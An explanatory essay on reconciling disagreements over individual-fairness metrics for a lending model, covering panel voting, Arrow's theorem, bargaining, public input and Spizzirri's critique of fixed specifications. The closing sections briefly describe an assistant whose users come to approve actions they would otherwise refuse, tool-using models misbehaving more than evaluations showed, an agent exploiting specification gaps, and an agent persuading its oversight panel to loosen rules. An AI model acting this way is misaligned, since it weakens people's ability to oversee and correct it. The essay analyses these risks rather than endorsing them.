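In *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, Bechavod and Roth (2022) let a panel decide which differences in treatment are unfair. Each member objects when the model treats two people too differently by that member's own standard. A pair counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects. The model has to satisfy every member's metric if one objection is enough, but if the whole panel must object, it has to respect only the similarities that all members accept.

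Suppose a lender has a five-member panel whose members all give income a weight of 1 but give postcode weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The income coefficient stays at 0.5, and ε and δ stay at 0.1.

| Objections needed for a violation | Highest postcode coefficient that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.50 |

The original coefficient of 0.3 passes only if a violation requires at least four objections. Bechavod and Roth point out that members' tasks are the same whatever γ is, so one set of answers is enough to test every value of γ. Someone still has to choose γ, and that choice determines how much protection a minority view gets.

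Their method trains a model as people arrive and limits how quickly violations accumulate, but it doesn't produce a certificate. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) extends it to any voting rule under which an extra objection never cancels a violation. Over T rounds, the number of violations grows no faster than T^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, that allows 1,000 violations in 10,000 rounds and a million in 100 million, so violations become rarer but may never stop.

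Voting on pairs can also give inconsistent results. Suppose that on a panel of three, one member thinks applicants X, Y and Z are all alike, another thinks only X and Y are alike, and the third thinks only Y and Z are. A majority then agrees that X and Y are alike, and a majority agrees that Y and Z are, but only one member thinks X and Z are. A model that must give similar applicants identical scores has to score all three the same, although most of the panel would allow different scores for X and Z.

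The panel could instead rank whole metrics, but this runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may rank the options in any order. Arrow proved that no voting rule always produces a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
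- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Transitive means that if the group ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.

The theorem allows voters to hold any ranking, but real disagreements may be more orderly. If the panel disagrees only about the weight on postcode, and each member likes a weight less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, the median weight, here 0.5, beats every other weight in a majority vote. That weight allows a postcode coefficient of up to 0.25, the same limit as when three members must object. When several features are in dispute, often no option beats all the others.

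### Bargaining and public deliberation

Bargaining accounts for how strongly people feel about the options, as well as how they rank them. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

Suppose one official wants a postcode coefficient of 0.3, the other wants 0.05, and each one's satisfaction falls steadily as the coefficient moves away from their ideal. If failing to agree would stop all lending, and each official considers that exactly as bad as the other's ideal, the rule picks 0.175. If the lender would instead keep its current coefficient of 0.3, the official who wants 0.3 gains nothing from any deal, and the coefficient stays at 0.3. So the result depends on a baseline, as definitions of harm do.

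Deliberation may change what people want. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* suggests merging arbiters' views when they differ slightly and having the arbiters discuss larger differences. If they still can't agree, one can turn to procedural fairness, which concerns whether the decision process was fair.

The best-known exercise in public input for an AI system is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the results into a list of principles and trained a model on it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles. The paper also notes that the majority's principles govern the model for everyone,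 including users who voted against them.

Most statements attracted wide agreement, but the public might still disagree on a similarity metric. The statements were in ordinary language, and people who all want a chatbot to be fair can disagree about whether the metric should take postcodes into account.

Newer projects use AI to gather opinions from more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) uses an AI interviewer that holds a short conversation with each participant and then promises to try to represent them. The interviewer asks one question at a time and may not ask for percentages. These interviews might reveal someone's general opinion of a policy, but not the numbers needed for a metric.

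### Published assumptions and review dates

Even if nobody agrees on the postcode weight, the lender can show how its result depends on it. For any weight w of at least 0.1, the original scorer's largest gap is 0.05 + 0.03/w. The lender could therefore certify that the scorer passes for every postcode weight of 0.6 or more. The officials could then see that the scorer passes with the weight of 1 that one of them wants and fails with the weight of 0 that the other wants.

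Publishing the whole formula would also reveal the scorer, because anyone who knows ε can work out both coefficients from the gaps at two different weights. A lender that wants to keep its model secret could publish only the cut-off of 0.6, perhaps with a cryptographic proof.

Causal assumptions need the same treatment. Valério and colleagues audited three classifiers on the Adult data for bias against women. Without any assumptions about the order of causes, the results pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. When they assumed that sex, race, age and native country come before everything else, the results showed, with high confidence, unfairness to women. A certificate that gave only one of these results would mislead its readers.

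*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) lists questions that expose such assumptions, including what people take race to be and what justifies keeping almost everything about a person fixed except their race. If the lender answers these questions in the certificate, critics can say exactly which answer they reject.

The lender can also set a date for reviewing the metric and name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a 10 per cent rise in prices or 1 per cent of applicants falling outside the input domain. Rerunning the verifier on a small model takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into reconvening the panel and, if the metric changes, retraining the model. Each review also gives the lender a chance to lobby for a weaker metric.

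### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that fixed specifications of values are not enough to keep increasingly capable and autonomous AI systems in line with human values. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale. And a widely used AI system changes the world, so the concepts in its specification no longer fit.

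In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train an assistant to get users' explicit approval before it takes important actions. Over time, users become attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still meets the written definition of consent, but the definition no longer captures what its authors cared about.

Spizzirri thinks solutions to these problems undermine each other. More data on people's choices mostly records more of their conflicting values. A system can keep several values separate, but it has to trade them off when it acts. The same objections apply to some of the guarantees above. If values have no common scale, there are no correct weights for rival specifications, and a majority vote settles a conflict only by overriding the minority. Certifying against every metric in a set doesn't need a common scale, but the set may still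 go out of date.

The obvious reply is to revise the specification and verify the system against each version. The lender could keep its current scorer until the verifier has certified a new one under the new metric, so applicants always deal with a certified scorer. Spizzirri anticipates this reply and calls it "periodic re-closure", but the system still optimises for a fixed target between updates.

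This answer is a weak objection in the lender's case, because the scorer doesn't search for loopholes and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. It is a much stronger objection to relying on periodic proofs for a capable agent, because more frequent updates would shorten the time the agent has to exploit a gap without removing it.

Spizzirri also cites tests in which advanced models with access to tools misbehaved far more often than standard evaluations had suggested. These tests show that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, but not that a system with an open specification would have behaved better.

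An open specification, in Spizzirri's sense, changes continuously through interaction with people, as do the concepts it uses. The paper doesn't describe a working example, and Spizzirri concedes that there is force in the objection that the idea is only a placeholder for a solution. An open specification would also be hard to combine with proof, because a verifier needs a fixed statement to check.

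A verifier could still check limits on how the specification changes. For example, it could prove that the software never installs an update without the panel's approval. Spizzirri likewise recommends verifying the process by which values develop, but warns that the rules for monitoring that process could themselves become fixed and outdated.

A lender could keep some requirements permanent and let others change. For example, it could require every version of the scorer to treat two applicants similarly whenever both officials call them similar, while letting the panel reconsider the weight on postcode each year. The same arrangement could work for an AI agent, with a permanent ban on causing a few agreed disasters and a panel that regularly revises the other rules. But an agent that talks to the panel might persuade its members to loosen those rules, and each new version could then provably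 satisfy the looser rules.
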